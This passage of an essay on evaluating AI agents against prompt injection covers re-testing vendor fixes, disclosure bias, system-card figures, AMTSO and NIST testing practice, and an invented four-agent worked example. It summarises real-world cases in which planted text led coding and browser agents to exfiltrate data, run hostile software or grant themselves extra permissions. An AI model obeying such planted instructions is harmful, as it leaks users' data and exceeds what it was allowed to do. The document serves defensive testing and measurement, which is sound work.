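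A low p-value shows that something changed but does not identify the cause. The vendor may have fixed the flaw, replaced the model for unrelated reasons or moved the tester's account to a different group of users. The test itself may also have broken, for example if the planted page has stopped loading.

### A general fix or one blocked string

When a published payload stops working, the vendor may have fixed the weakness behind it or merely blocked that text. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking a specific prompt does little to protect users, because attackers will find another, often on the same day. A tester can check whether a particular fix is this narrow by running variants of the payload.

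These invented results show what a tester might see after three kinds of change:

| | Before | One string blocked | General fix | Tool switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payload succeeded | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ten variants, ten runs each, succeeded | 65 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ordinary task completed, no payload | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

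When a published exploit stops working, the vendor may have blocked one string, fixed the underlying flaw, or switched off a tool. Re-running the original payload can't distinguish these changes. If the vendor only blocked a string, most variants of the payload should still work, and the product is almost as vulnerable as before. An ordinary task that needs the tool separates the other two cases, because it fails if the vendor stopped the attack by removing something the user needed.

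The tester has to run the variants both before and after the change, because a variant that fails in June may never have worked. The hundred runs are not independent, so it is safer to compare each variant's success rate before and after the change than to pool the runs. If the product had not changed, each variant's rate would be as likely to rise as to fall, leaving ties aside, and the chance that all ten would move in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

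Some fixes will fall between these cases. A filter might catch close rewordings but miss a translation, so the tester should report the rate for each variant. Keeping a few variants out of the first report to the vendor also helps, because a vendor that has seen all of them could block each one individually. The tester can hand over the rest as soon as the re-test is finished. Radware says many versions of its email would have worked before OpenAI's fix, but it reports no tests of them afterwards. In January 2026, Radware announced ZombieAgent, another attack on ChatGPT, which it says initially resembles ShadowLeak (Radware, 2026). OpenAI's fix had evidently not ended that general kind of attack.

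Changing only the wording of an attack may not be enough to test a fix. LayerX found a flaw in the ordinary program code of Anthropic's Chrome extension that let other extensions give Claude commands. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's patch blocked this in the extension's standard mode, but an attacker could switch to a privileged mode and continue. According to *Open Sesame!*, LayerX got past the patch within three hours. A tester who re-ran the original attack only in standard mode would have recorded a successful fix.

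### Dating the runs and keeping a reference

The simplest remedy is to save a full record of every run:

- the date and time, with the time zone
- the product's build number and any model name that it displays or returns
- the region, account and account tier
- the permission mode, reasoning effort and connected tools
- the exact payload and the complete transcript

The region matters because a vendor may release a feature in some countries first. The time is especially important for chatbots and browser agents that don't disclose their model, because the tester may later be able to match that time to an announced update. Release notes are worth saving too, because vendors can edit them.

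TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that Manifold Security found two unpatched flaws in version 1.0.80 of the Claude extension, released on 7 July 2026, and said that the vulnerable code had not changed in eight updates. Because Manifold gave the build number, Anthropic can check that claim and users can see whether it applies to them. The extension had been at version 1.0.70 two months earlier, so an undated result could refer to any of several builds.

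Testers should also run the products on the same days, in mixed order. Suppose products A and B both break in 60 per cent of runs on Monday, and an update on Wednesday morning cuts A's rate to 20 per cent. If the tester runs B early in the week and A at the end, A seems to break a third as often as B. In the reverse order, the two look equal and the tester misses the improvement. With 20 runs of each product every day from Monday to Friday, A would break in about 24 of its first 40 runs and 12 of its last 60. The daily figures show the drop, but the overall rate of 36 per cent is wrong for both versions of A. If B's results stay steady, a change in the test is a less likely cause of the drop. Using several accounts can help reveal a staged roll-out.

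Facchini's study compared older models with their successors, but it ran only the two OpenAI models on the same day. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the older model's results came from a year earlier. Facchini therefore describes each of those comparisons as one between a model and its "successor plus one year", because the effect of changing the model can't be separated from the effect of the year between runs.

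A reference model can show whether the test has changed. The tester runs the same payloads on an open-weight model that stays fixed, using the same planted pages, tools and judge. If a product's break rate falls from 80 to 10 per cent while the reference stays near 60, the product has probably changed. If the reference also falls, from 60 to 12 per cent, the cause is more likely something the two tests share, such as a page that no longer displays the payload. The comparison can't reveal a fault in the vendor's software, such as a browser that fails to load the page, so the tester still has to confirm that the payload reached the model.

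The reference is best run on the tester's own machine, with the same software each time, because a hosted copy may change even when its weights are public. Abraham and Bucknall note that the hosting company Together AI states the numerical precision it uses to serve gpt-oss-120b, but another host, Groq, does not. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Replicate, a third host, labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the copy has not changed.

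If a commercial model judges which runs count as breaks, an update to that model can change the results even when every product has stayed the same. The tester can check for this by having the judge rescore the saved transcripts from the first round. If the scores change, both rounds need to be scored with the same version of the judge.

Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. For an exploit, that means a new round after a new build, after a vendor announces a fix and after publication. Some changes are unannounced, so it also makes sense to add a round a few weeks later even if nothing seems to have changed. The tester also has to check that the old name still points to the old model. Facchini tested Google's gemini-3.7-flash on 14 September 2026. From 8 October, Google sent requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash, so anyone who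 repeated the test later that month with the same settings would have measured a different model.

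## What vendors and researchers choose to disclose

Testers can re-run only published exploits, and buyers can read only the results that vendors release. Researchers choose which products to attack and which results to write up, while vendors choose which flaws to announce and which parts of a product to test in a system card. These choices can make one product look worse than another before anyone has run a comparison.

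### Breaks get published and holds don't

A researcher who hijacks a well-known agent can write a blog post about it and may earn a bounty, but one who tries for a week and fails usually publishes nothing. The public record therefore contains many successful attacks and few reports of agents resisting them, and it seldom shows how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

Reviews of the research have the same bias. The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies, which found that every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection and that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. The vulnerability finding is solid, because one successful attack on each agent is enough to establish it. The 85 per cent figure is a much less reliable estimate of how often such attacks work, because researchers whose attacks mostly failed had less reason to publish.

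Researchers also need access to a product before they can attack it. In Anthropic's browser tests from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview resisted attacks far better than the company's other models when all of them ran without safeguards. But VentureBeat points out that it was not yet for sale, so most independent researchers could not look for its weaknesses.

Many testers, including LayerX and PromptArmor, sell defences. A company that sells browser protection gains little by announcing that a browser withstood its attacks, so those results are especially likely to go unreported.

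### Fifteen reports in fifteen days

In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day on flaws in AI tools, under the heading The Month of AI Bugs. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarises the first fifteen, which covered ten products:

| Product | Reports | Outcome in the summary's headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 1 | CVE-2025-54132 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 | CVE-2025-53773 |
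| Amp | 1 | Fixed |
| Devin | 3 | None given |
| Google Jules | 3 | None given |
| OpenHands | 2 | None given |
| ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code and Anthropic's file-access server | 1 each | None given |

Where an entry is "None given", the vendor may still have fixed the flaw, and a CVE may exist that the headline leaves out.

The reports on Copilot and Amp describe nearly the same flaw. In each case, planted text could lead the coding agent to edit its own settings and give itself permission to run more commands. The Copilot headline includes a CVE number, while the Amp headline is marked only "Fixed", so someone searching for CVEs might find the Copilot flaw and miss the one in Amp.

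Rehberger gave vendors 90 or 120 days before publishing. Willison writes that in "an alarming number of cases" the vendor had not fixed the problem by then, and suspects that most of these were flaws the vendor could not fix without making the tool much less useful. For instance, a coding agent that can't run commands or reach the internet can't do much of its job.

Warnings about one product don't always reach the makers of another. One of the two attacks on OpenHands got the agent to download and run hostile software. Rehberger had used the same attack against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use in October 2024.

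Devin and Jules account for six of the fifteen reports, but that doesn't necessarily make them the least safe, because the count depends partly on how Rehberger divided up the work. In the first Devin report, Rehberger found that the agent had no protection against planted commands, and the other two described what an attacker could do as a result. Another researcher might have put all three into one post. The choice of products also depended on what Rehberger was willing to spend, since testing Devin cost $500.

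The series is strong evidence that injection flaws were widespread in 2025. It can't show what share of products had them, because a month of bug reports leaves out products that resisted the attacks.

### Which flaws receive a CVE

Vendors often decide for themselves whether a flaw in their product gets a CVE, and their decisions about agents are hard to predict.

None of the flaws in Comment and Control got a CVE, though other flaws in Gemini CLI and Claude Code did later in 2026. The Next Web also mentions three CVEs for a server that Anthropic wrote to let AI models work with code repositories.

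Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has been just as inconsistent. The Copilot flaw in the Rehberger series got a CVE, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) lists three more, one for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and two for Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. All four involve prompt injection, but so did the Copilot Agent flaw that got no CVE.

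This is partly because a CVE suits a mistake in ordinary program code. In Semantic Kernel, planted text could make the system run an attacker's code because of how the framework connected the model's output to its tools. Programmers can fix that connection and state which version contains the fix. If a model treats a sentence in a stranger's email as true, there may be no faulty line of code to change.

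This doesn't explain every case. Anthropic blocked one of the commands Guan had used by changing ordinary code, so an advisory could have named the versions without that change.

Other flaws may never appear in any public record because they fall outside a vendor's rules about scope. For example, Anthropic says its security reviewer isn't meant to withstand prompt injection, and OpenAI's safety bounty has a reproducibility threshold. A vendor with thousands of reports to read needs some rule of this kind.

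### Reasons for keeping quiet

The usual argument for withholding details is that attackers could use them before users have updated. This argument is especially strong for prompt injection, because the payload is often plain text and a short description may be enough to reconstruct it. But it only justifies withholding details temporarily. Guan waited six months after reporting a flaw to Anthropic before he published it, and the company had still issued no advisory.

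Vendors can also argue that users have no new version to install. Many agents run on the vendor's servers, so a fix reaches everyone at once and an advisory would give them nothing to do. Customers may still need to know they were exposed, so they can check whether data leaked before the fix and replace any stolen credentials. A vendor can issue a CVE for an online service, as happened with EchoLeak. According to Cross, the flaw meant a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything.

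The argument is even weaker for Comment and Control, because the projects that kept their workflows on an old version needed an advisory most.

A harder problem is that some flaws have no complete fix. The Next Web describes prompt injection as a grey zone, closer to emergent model behaviour than to a code bug, with only partial remedies available. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A notice that version 2.1 fixes the flaw could give users false confidence if a reworded attack still works.

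The Next Web replies that a stolen access token does the same damage however the attacker got it, and that attackers are already exploiting such flaws. Even without promising a fix, an advisory can describe the danger and recommend a precaution, as Anthropic did when it advised people to use its security reviewer only on trusted pull requests. But Anthropic put that advice in the product's documentation, where people who had already installed the tool were unlikely to look.

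Vendors have similar reasons for limiting what they put in system cards. When Anthropic asked another of its models to review the alignment section of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, it explained that it did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it had not substantiated. These limits are reasonable, but vendors can still publish success rates within them. In the same card, Anthropic published detailed success rates for its browser attacks without printing the attacks.

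### Why counts of CVEs and bounties don't measure safety

The number of CVEs for a product depends on how many flaws it has, what share of them researchers find and what share of those the vendor lists:

number of CVEs = flaws × share found × share listed

Suppose product A has 20 flaws. Researchers find 10 of them, and the vendor issues CVEs for 8. Product B has 40 flaws but is less popular, so researchers find only 8 of them, and its vendor issues CVEs for 2. Product B then has a quarter as many CVEs as product A, even though it has twice as many flaws.

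The count also depends on how the vendor built the product. An agent that users install on their own computers includes a lot of ordinary software that can be assigned CVEs, while a similar agent on the vendor's servers may have the same weaknesses and no public entries. A vendor that starts to publish every flaw will also seem to have become less safe, even though its users are better informed.

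Bounties are also a poor measure of a product's security. A vendor that raises its payments attracts more researchers, who find more flaws, so total payments go up as the product improves. Comment and Control showed that individual payments don't track severity either.

CVEs are still useful for their intended purpose. People can use them to check whether the version they run has a known flaw, and testers can use them to find out when it was fixed.

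### Four vendors in spring 2026

System cards might seem a better basis for comparison, since they contain measurements. VentureBeat compared what four vendors published about prompt injection in the spring of 2026:

| Subject of the test | Setting | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser environments | Written by professionals | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
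| GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Already known | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Gemini 3 | None reported | None reported | No figure |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | From the public benchmark | 17.6% succeeded without the guardrails, 1.75% with them |

**Anthropic** tested Opus 4.8 on four kinds of work: tool calling, coding, operating a computer through its screen, and web browsing. The browser results drew the most attention. Professional red-teamers had looked for new attacks in complex web pages, and Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 environments that it had kept out of training. A program in each environment checked whether the attack worked. The rate covers only injections that reached the model, so pages it never opened don't count as resisted attacks.

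The 31.5 per cent rate applies to Opus 4.8 with "thinking" on, a setting that lets the model reason before it acts. With thinking off, the rate was 17.8 per cent. Anthropic's safeguards, which include detectors trained on the model's internal activity, cut these rates to 0.5 per cent and zero respectively.

In this test, the red-teamers adapted their attacks to an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the finished attacks on the others, so VentureBeat's description of an attacker that adapted in real time isn't quite right. Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks may therefore miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7, at 40.0 per cent, also looks somewhat worse by comparison than it should, because the attacks were developed against it.

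Even within this one test, the ranking of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 depends on whether you compare the results with or without safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time against Mythos Preview, far less often than against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, they succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against Mythos Preview and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The 0.5 per cent figure applies to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own browser products. VentureBeat notes that the safeguards don't come with the API, so a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 would be closer to the rate without safeguards.

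Safeguards also change which surface is more vulnerable. Without them, Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable in the browser than in coding, where 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Safeguards lowered the coding rate only to 2.09 per cent, which left coding more vulnerable than the browser. With safeguards, an attacker given 200 attempts still succeeded in 37.5 per cent of coding scenarios.

**OpenAI** reported one row of figures in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). They come from a test in which known attacks appeared in data from connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email and file storage. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4, 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 0.649 for GPT-5.1. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks or explain how it calculated the score.

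If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't comment on the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls the analysis inadequate and argues that a test on which GPT-5.4 scored 99.8 per cent must be too easy to be realistic. But even an easy test can reveal a decline, and here the decline is probably the most useful information in the row.

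According to VentureBeat, **Google**'s launch materials for Gemini 3 claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection without giving a figure. Google's separate safety report covered red teaming, but not for prompt injection.

**Meta** publishes its models' weights and had no system card of the same kind. Its figures are for LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that developers can put around a model. One part is a classifier that looks for attacks, and another checks whether the agent is still doing what its user asked. Together they cut successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark by about 90 per cent. The reduction comes from the guardrails, so a developer who runs a Llama model without them doesn't get it.

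### How the fullest discloser can look worst

OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 cannot be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8, because the tests used different attacks on different surfaces, and one had safeguards that the other may not have had. OpenAI's score converts to a failure rate of 3.7 per cent, which makes GPT-5.5 look more than eight times safer than Opus 4.8 when set against Anthropic's figure of 31.5 per cent, but about seven times less safe when set against its figure of 0.5 per cent.

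VentureBeat opened its article with Anthropic's 31.5 per cent and treated the figure as a point in Anthropic's favour, but a hurried reader might remember only that Claude was hijacked in almost a third of attempts. Google could not get a headline like that because it had published no number.

A vendor that tests more surfaces is also more likely to find one where attacks often succeed. Attacks on two identical products might succeed in 1, 3, 8 and 30 per cent of attempts on four surfaces. If one vendor publishes all four figures and gets headlines about the 30 per cent, while the other publishes only the 3 per cent, the second vendor's product looks ten times safer.

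Making a test harder can also make a vendor's models look less secure. Anthropic commissioned harder attacks for its browser test because those in the previous version almost never worked on Opus 4.8. In an earlier version, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Comparing that figure with the 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 would wrongly suggest that Claude had become four times easier to hijack. Anthropic made its coding test harder too. The existing version of Gray Swan's Shade could not break Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic had Gray Swan train a stronger one.

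Publishing more doesn't make a product safer either. Anthropic chose the tests and wrote the summary, which describes Opus 4.8 as more robust than every competing frontier model. The claim rests on a one-week competition, run by Gray Swan, in which the models' names were hidden from the attackers. The rivals ran with their normal protections and Claude ran without its extra safeguards, so the conditions if anything favoured the rivals. That makes the competition better evidence than any comparison between system cards, although it had only 12 scenarios and Anthropic commissioned it.

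Anthropic also disclosed unfavourable results. It reports a slight regression from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the coding test with safeguards on, and adds that the newer model better balances resisting attacks with avoiding false alarms. In the computer-use test, the safeguards appeared to raise the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 50.0 to 57.1 per cent. Anthropic explains that the difference came from a single test case out of 14, in which one attempt in 200 had succeeded. Without that explanation, a reader might have thought that the safeguards did harm.

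### The newest models

OpenAI has since disclosed more, and the system card for GPT-5.6, released in June 2026, had scores for two surfaces. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the flagship model, Sol, scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on function calling, in which the model uses other software to carry out actions. If OpenAI had reported only connectors, as it did for GPT-5.5, readers would have seen only the perfect score. NeuralTrust sells protection, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising the lower score, but it is right that agents do much of their work through function calls.

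By September OpenAI had dropped both tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that recent models had saturated them, with scores too close to perfect to be informative. Retiring an easy test is sensible, but without it nobody can compare Sol's 0.910 with the next model's score.

The replacement uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built. Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI describes the attacker and how it averaged the results, which it did not do for the connectors score. But it also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist attacks, and a model may do better against an attacker it was trained against. OpenAI included attackers kept out of training in its jailbreak tests, but does not mention doing so in its internal injection tests.

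An outside test suggests that the 0.21 per cent figure is a poor guide to other attacks. In PromptArmor's FrontierBreach benchmark, attacks against Astra succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time, more than thirty times as often.

A flagship model's score may not apply to the cheaper models that many customers use. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80 per cent. These figures are second-hand, taken from a blog's account of OpenAI's system card. If they come from the same test as Astra's, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol, and 20 times as often against Luna, as against Astra.

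Anthropic's later cards also covered prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection while coding, operating a computer and browsing. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in the contents of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

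The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and its headline suggests that Anthropic may have solved the problem. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the result applies to Anthropic's own software, where attacks on Opus 4.8 already succeeded in at most 0.5 per cent of attempts. If the scenarios were the ones from May, the red-teamers had written the attacks for Opus 4.7. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the result would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3 per cent of similar tasks.

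The gap in disclosure between Anthropic and OpenAI has narrowed. Both now report attack rates for indirect injection, and both have had Gray Swan test their models. Their main in-house figures still aren't comparable because each company uses its own attackers and tasks. Until more vendors publish results from the same outside test, a buyer will learn more from a benchmark that covers several companies' models.

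Google now discloses more too. The tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Damianakis and Psounis cite include success rates for adaptive attackers, which were missing for Gemini 3 in the spring. The earlier lack of disclosure was a poor guide to how Google's models would perform, since Gemini 4 Carbon had a lower attack success rate in FrontierBreach than either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

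## A protocol for a fair comparison, with a worked example

Antivirus testers faced most of these problems before AI agents existed. Antivirus products change from day to day, vendors dispute results, and a laboratory's choice of samples can decide which product wins. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus companies and testing laboratories, has published guidance on such tests since 2008.

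### What antivirus testing settled

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets rules for how testers and vendors treat each other. The tester sends a test plan to every vendor at about the same time, between five business days and two months before the test starts. The plan covers the test's purpose, method and scoring. It also includes a policy on versions, since nobody can predict exact version numbers. It describes where the malware samples come from but doesn't include them. A vendor may ask to be left out, but the tester may refuse.

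AMTSO also forbids vendors to change a product during a test specifically to affect the result, though ordinary updates may continue. Vendors who formally take part must disclose any "golden sample", a version that does unusually well in tests and that ordinary customers never receive. The published report must give the versions, the dates, the source of funding and any conflicts of interest, and it should mention any product whose vendor had already seen the samples.

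These rules make a test easier to check, though AMTSO itself points out that following them does not make a result accurate. They also work without every vendor's cooperation. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) covers a test of eight antivirus products and lists the exact version of each. Only two of the eight vendors formally took part, but AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with a later version of the standard.

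Antivirus testers also had to give up on identical conditions. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing In-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) explains that once products began to rely on the vendor's servers, a laboratory could no longer freeze a product and re-run it later. Agent testers have the same problem, which is one reason to run the products at the same time.

AMTSO has begun to extend its work to AI. Its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) records an AI security test that gave vendors notice under the same procedure. A working group also wrote AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which cover products that protect agents, such as filters and monitors. AMTSO adopted the guidelines in September 2026, according to its *Documents* page.

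In the June draft, an attack normally counts as a valid test only if it works when the protective product is absent or switched off. Otherwise the product might get credit for stopping a harmless attack. Someone comparing the agents themselves usually can't run this check, because they can't switch off a vendor's built-in safeguards. They can partly replace it by showing that the attack still works on a fixed open-weight model.

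### What NIST's documents add

NIST published two relevant documents in early 2026. The first, draft AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because only repeated runs show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task.

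The second document, NIST's finished report AI 800-3, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the wider population, it suggests a mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI system's ability. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but rely on more assumptions about the data.

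Neither document was written for comparing vendors' agents under attack. The international measurement network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent evaluations and red teaming. A tester therefore has to assemble a procedure from several sources.

### The procedure

No standards body has adopted the ten steps below as a set.

1. Write down the claim and the analysis before the first run. Name the harm, the settings and the main comparisons, and decide what will happen if a payload doesn't arrive or a product updates. To prove the date without revealing the plan, publish a hash of it. Label any later comparison as exploratory, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) did with its secondary tests.

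2. Choose the products by a rule that a stranger could apply, such as the five browser agents with the most users on a given date. If one of them proves impossible to test, list it anyway and give the reason.

3. Take exploits from several sources, preferably products outside the comparison, because an exploit's original target starts with a known failure. If the original target has to stay in, mark its row.

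4. Build a family of variants that try different ways of persuading the agent, since rewordings of one trick add little information. Keep a few in reserve. A vendor whose product runs on its own servers may be able to read every payload the tester sends, even before receiving a report.

5. Spend equal effort on every product. Send the unchanged family to all of them first. If there is time for tailoring, give each product the same people, hours and number of attempts, and report those results separately.

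6. Run two controls. Each product does the same task without the payload, which shows whether it works at all. A fixed open-weight model gets the full family, which shows whether the test has changed. It also helps to put a harmless invented fact wherever a payload will go and ask the agent about it, to confirm that text from that place arrives.

7. Divide the runs into blocks. Each block includes every product and variant in random order, with a fresh session for each run. If a product updates between blocks, both versions will then have faced the full family.

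8. Judge what the agent did, preferably with a check that treats every product alike, such as whether a marker file reached the tester's server. Where a person or model has to read transcripts, remove the product names and shuffle them. Style may still give a vendor away, so estimate the judge's error rates for each product.

9. Notify every vendor on the same day, after the first round, with the same deadline for replies. If some vendors dispute their results and others don't, say so. AMTSO requires this when access to the dispute process was restricted, and it is sensible in any case, because a vendor who checks its results will mainly report the errors that hurt it.

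10. Publish the number of runs that held, broke and were not reached for every variant and product, even if nothing broke. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because other researchers' logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. The payloads themselves can stay private while they still work.

AMTSO's practice differs from the ninth step because its testers announce the plan beforehand. An antivirus vendor that knows the test date still has to deal with samples it hasn't seen. An agent vendor could use the same warning to watch for the tester's account or add a temporary filter, and it may never have agreed to AMTSO's ban on doing so. It is safer to tell vendors afterwards if they haven't agreed to such a ban.

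### An invented comparison of four agents

The products and figures in this example are invented. A company uses browser agent A and wants to know whether agent B, C or D would obey less often when a web page tells it to upload a private file.

The company's tester takes five published exploits, all first found on other products, and writes four variants of each. Two of the four put the instruction in the page's visible text and two hide it in the page's code. That makes 20 variants, and the tester runs each one ten times on each product. Five of those runs are in the first block, on Monday and Tuesday, and the other five are in the second, on Wednesday and Thursday. A run counts as a break if the file, which contains only a marker, reaches the tester's server.

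The main comparisons in the plan are A against B, A against C and A against D. The plan excludes runs that the payload never reaches. If a product updates, only the version in use at the end counts.

A simple count gives this table:

| Product | Runs | Broke | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| A | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 46 | 23% |

The company would probably conclude that it should switch to D, with B as second choice, and stay away from C.

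The controls and logs change this. In the clean runs, B answered questions about a fact in the visible text but never about one in the page's code. B's software removes hidden text before the model sees the page, so half the payloads never reached the model. C's build number changed on Tuesday night, and its breaks fell from 40 in the first block to 6 in the second.

The counts for each variant are more informative. Every row lists the variants in the same order, starting with the one that worked best on A. C has two rows because each of its versions got only five runs per variant.

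| Product | Breaks, ten visible variants | Breaks, ten hidden variants |
|---|---|---|
| A (of 10 runs) | 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B (of 10 runs) | 8, 7, 2, 5, 1, 4, 0, 3, 0, 0 | Not reached |
| C before update (of 5) | 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| C after update (of 5) | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
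| D (of 10 runs) | 4, 1, 3, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

C's improvement is too consistent to be luck. Its attack success rate fell for 17 variants, stayed the same for three and rose for none. Attacks on the reference model succeeded in 61 of 100 runs in the first block and 58 in the second, so the test had hardly changed. C also completed all ten clean tasks after the update, which means the vendor had not simply switched off the agent's tools.

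C's vendor might have blocked payloads it saw on Monday and Tuesday. To check, the tester runs five reserve variants ten times each on A and C. The attack succeeds in 11 of 50 runs on A and 4 of 50 on C, so C's new protection seems to extend beyond the variants its vendor could have seen.

### Corrected rates and intervals

Runs of the same variant tend to have similar outcomes, so the tester treats each variant's break rate as one observation. With n variants whose rates have a standard deviation of s, the 95 per cent interval is

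average rate ± t × s/√n

where t is 2.09 for 20 variants and 2.26 for ten. A's 20 rates range from 0 to 70 per cent. They average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points, so the margin is 2.09 × 22.2/√20, or about 10 points either way. A formula that treated all 200 runs as independent would give 5.5.

| Product | Broke, of runs reached | Rate | 95% interval | Visible variants only |
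|---|---|---|---|---|
| C after update | 6 of 100 | 6% | 1–11% | 6% |
| D | 24 of 200 | 12% | 5–19% | 13% |
| A | 40 of 200 | 20% | 10–30% | 22% |
| B | 30 of 100 | 30% | 9–51% | 30% |
| C before update | 40 of 100 | 40% | 26–54% | 44% |

These intervals describe the wider population of similar attacks. If the company cared only about these exact 20 payloads, the choice of variants would add no uncertainty, and A's margin would shrink to about 5 points. The calculation also assumes that variants from the same exploit were no more alike than the rest. If they were, the tester would have to group them by exploit, and with only five groups the intervals would be much wider. The formula is only approximate for a rate as low as C's.

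For each of the three planned comparisons, the tester subtracts A's rate from the other product's rate on each variant, then averages the differences. The intervals below are wider than usual to account for the three comparisons.

| Compared with A | Difference in break rate | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|
| C after update | 14 points lower | 5 to 23 points lower |
| D | 8 points lower | 17 points lower to 1 point higher |
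| B, visible variants only | 8 points higher | 8 points lower to 24 points higher |

Only the updated version of C clearly breaks less often than A, though the first table put C last. D may also be better than A. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for the difference between them would have excluded zero, but the adjusted one doesn't. D and the updated C are too close to separate with this much data.

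B moves from second place to last, although its interval is so wide that B may be no worse than A. The 15 per cent in the first table would be the right rate for a company if half the attacks it faced were hidden, but attackers who know about B's defence can put their instructions in visible text.

The result changes again if the attacker can retry. At least one of ten runs succeeded for 12 of the 20 variants on A and 11 on D, so D's lower rate would be little help against someone who could try each variant ten times. The updated C's figure of five in 20 isn't comparable, because it had only five runs of each variant.

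The usual formula is not enough to estimate what would happen after many more attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five trials of each task to predict results over 60. Putting each task's observed rate straight into a formula gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points on three datasets. First estimating how the rates were spread across tasks cut the errors to between 1 and 7 points. The datasets included maths and science questions but no attacks, so the gain may differ for agents.

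### A version for one day

A tester with one day and little money can compare two products. The best use of the time is to run 20 different variants, drawn from at least three sources, once on each product. Adding three clean runs of each product brings the total to 46, which takes just under four hours at five minutes a run. Each run needs its own page address so that the tester can tell from the server's log whether the agent fetched the page, and the runs should alternate between the two products.

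Suppose A breaks under nine variants and B under two. One variant broke both products, eight broke only A and one broke only B. By McNemar's test, which counts only the nine variants with different outcomes, the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one between equally vulnerable products is

2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.04

If the logs and clean runs show no problems, these results would justify the following sentence:

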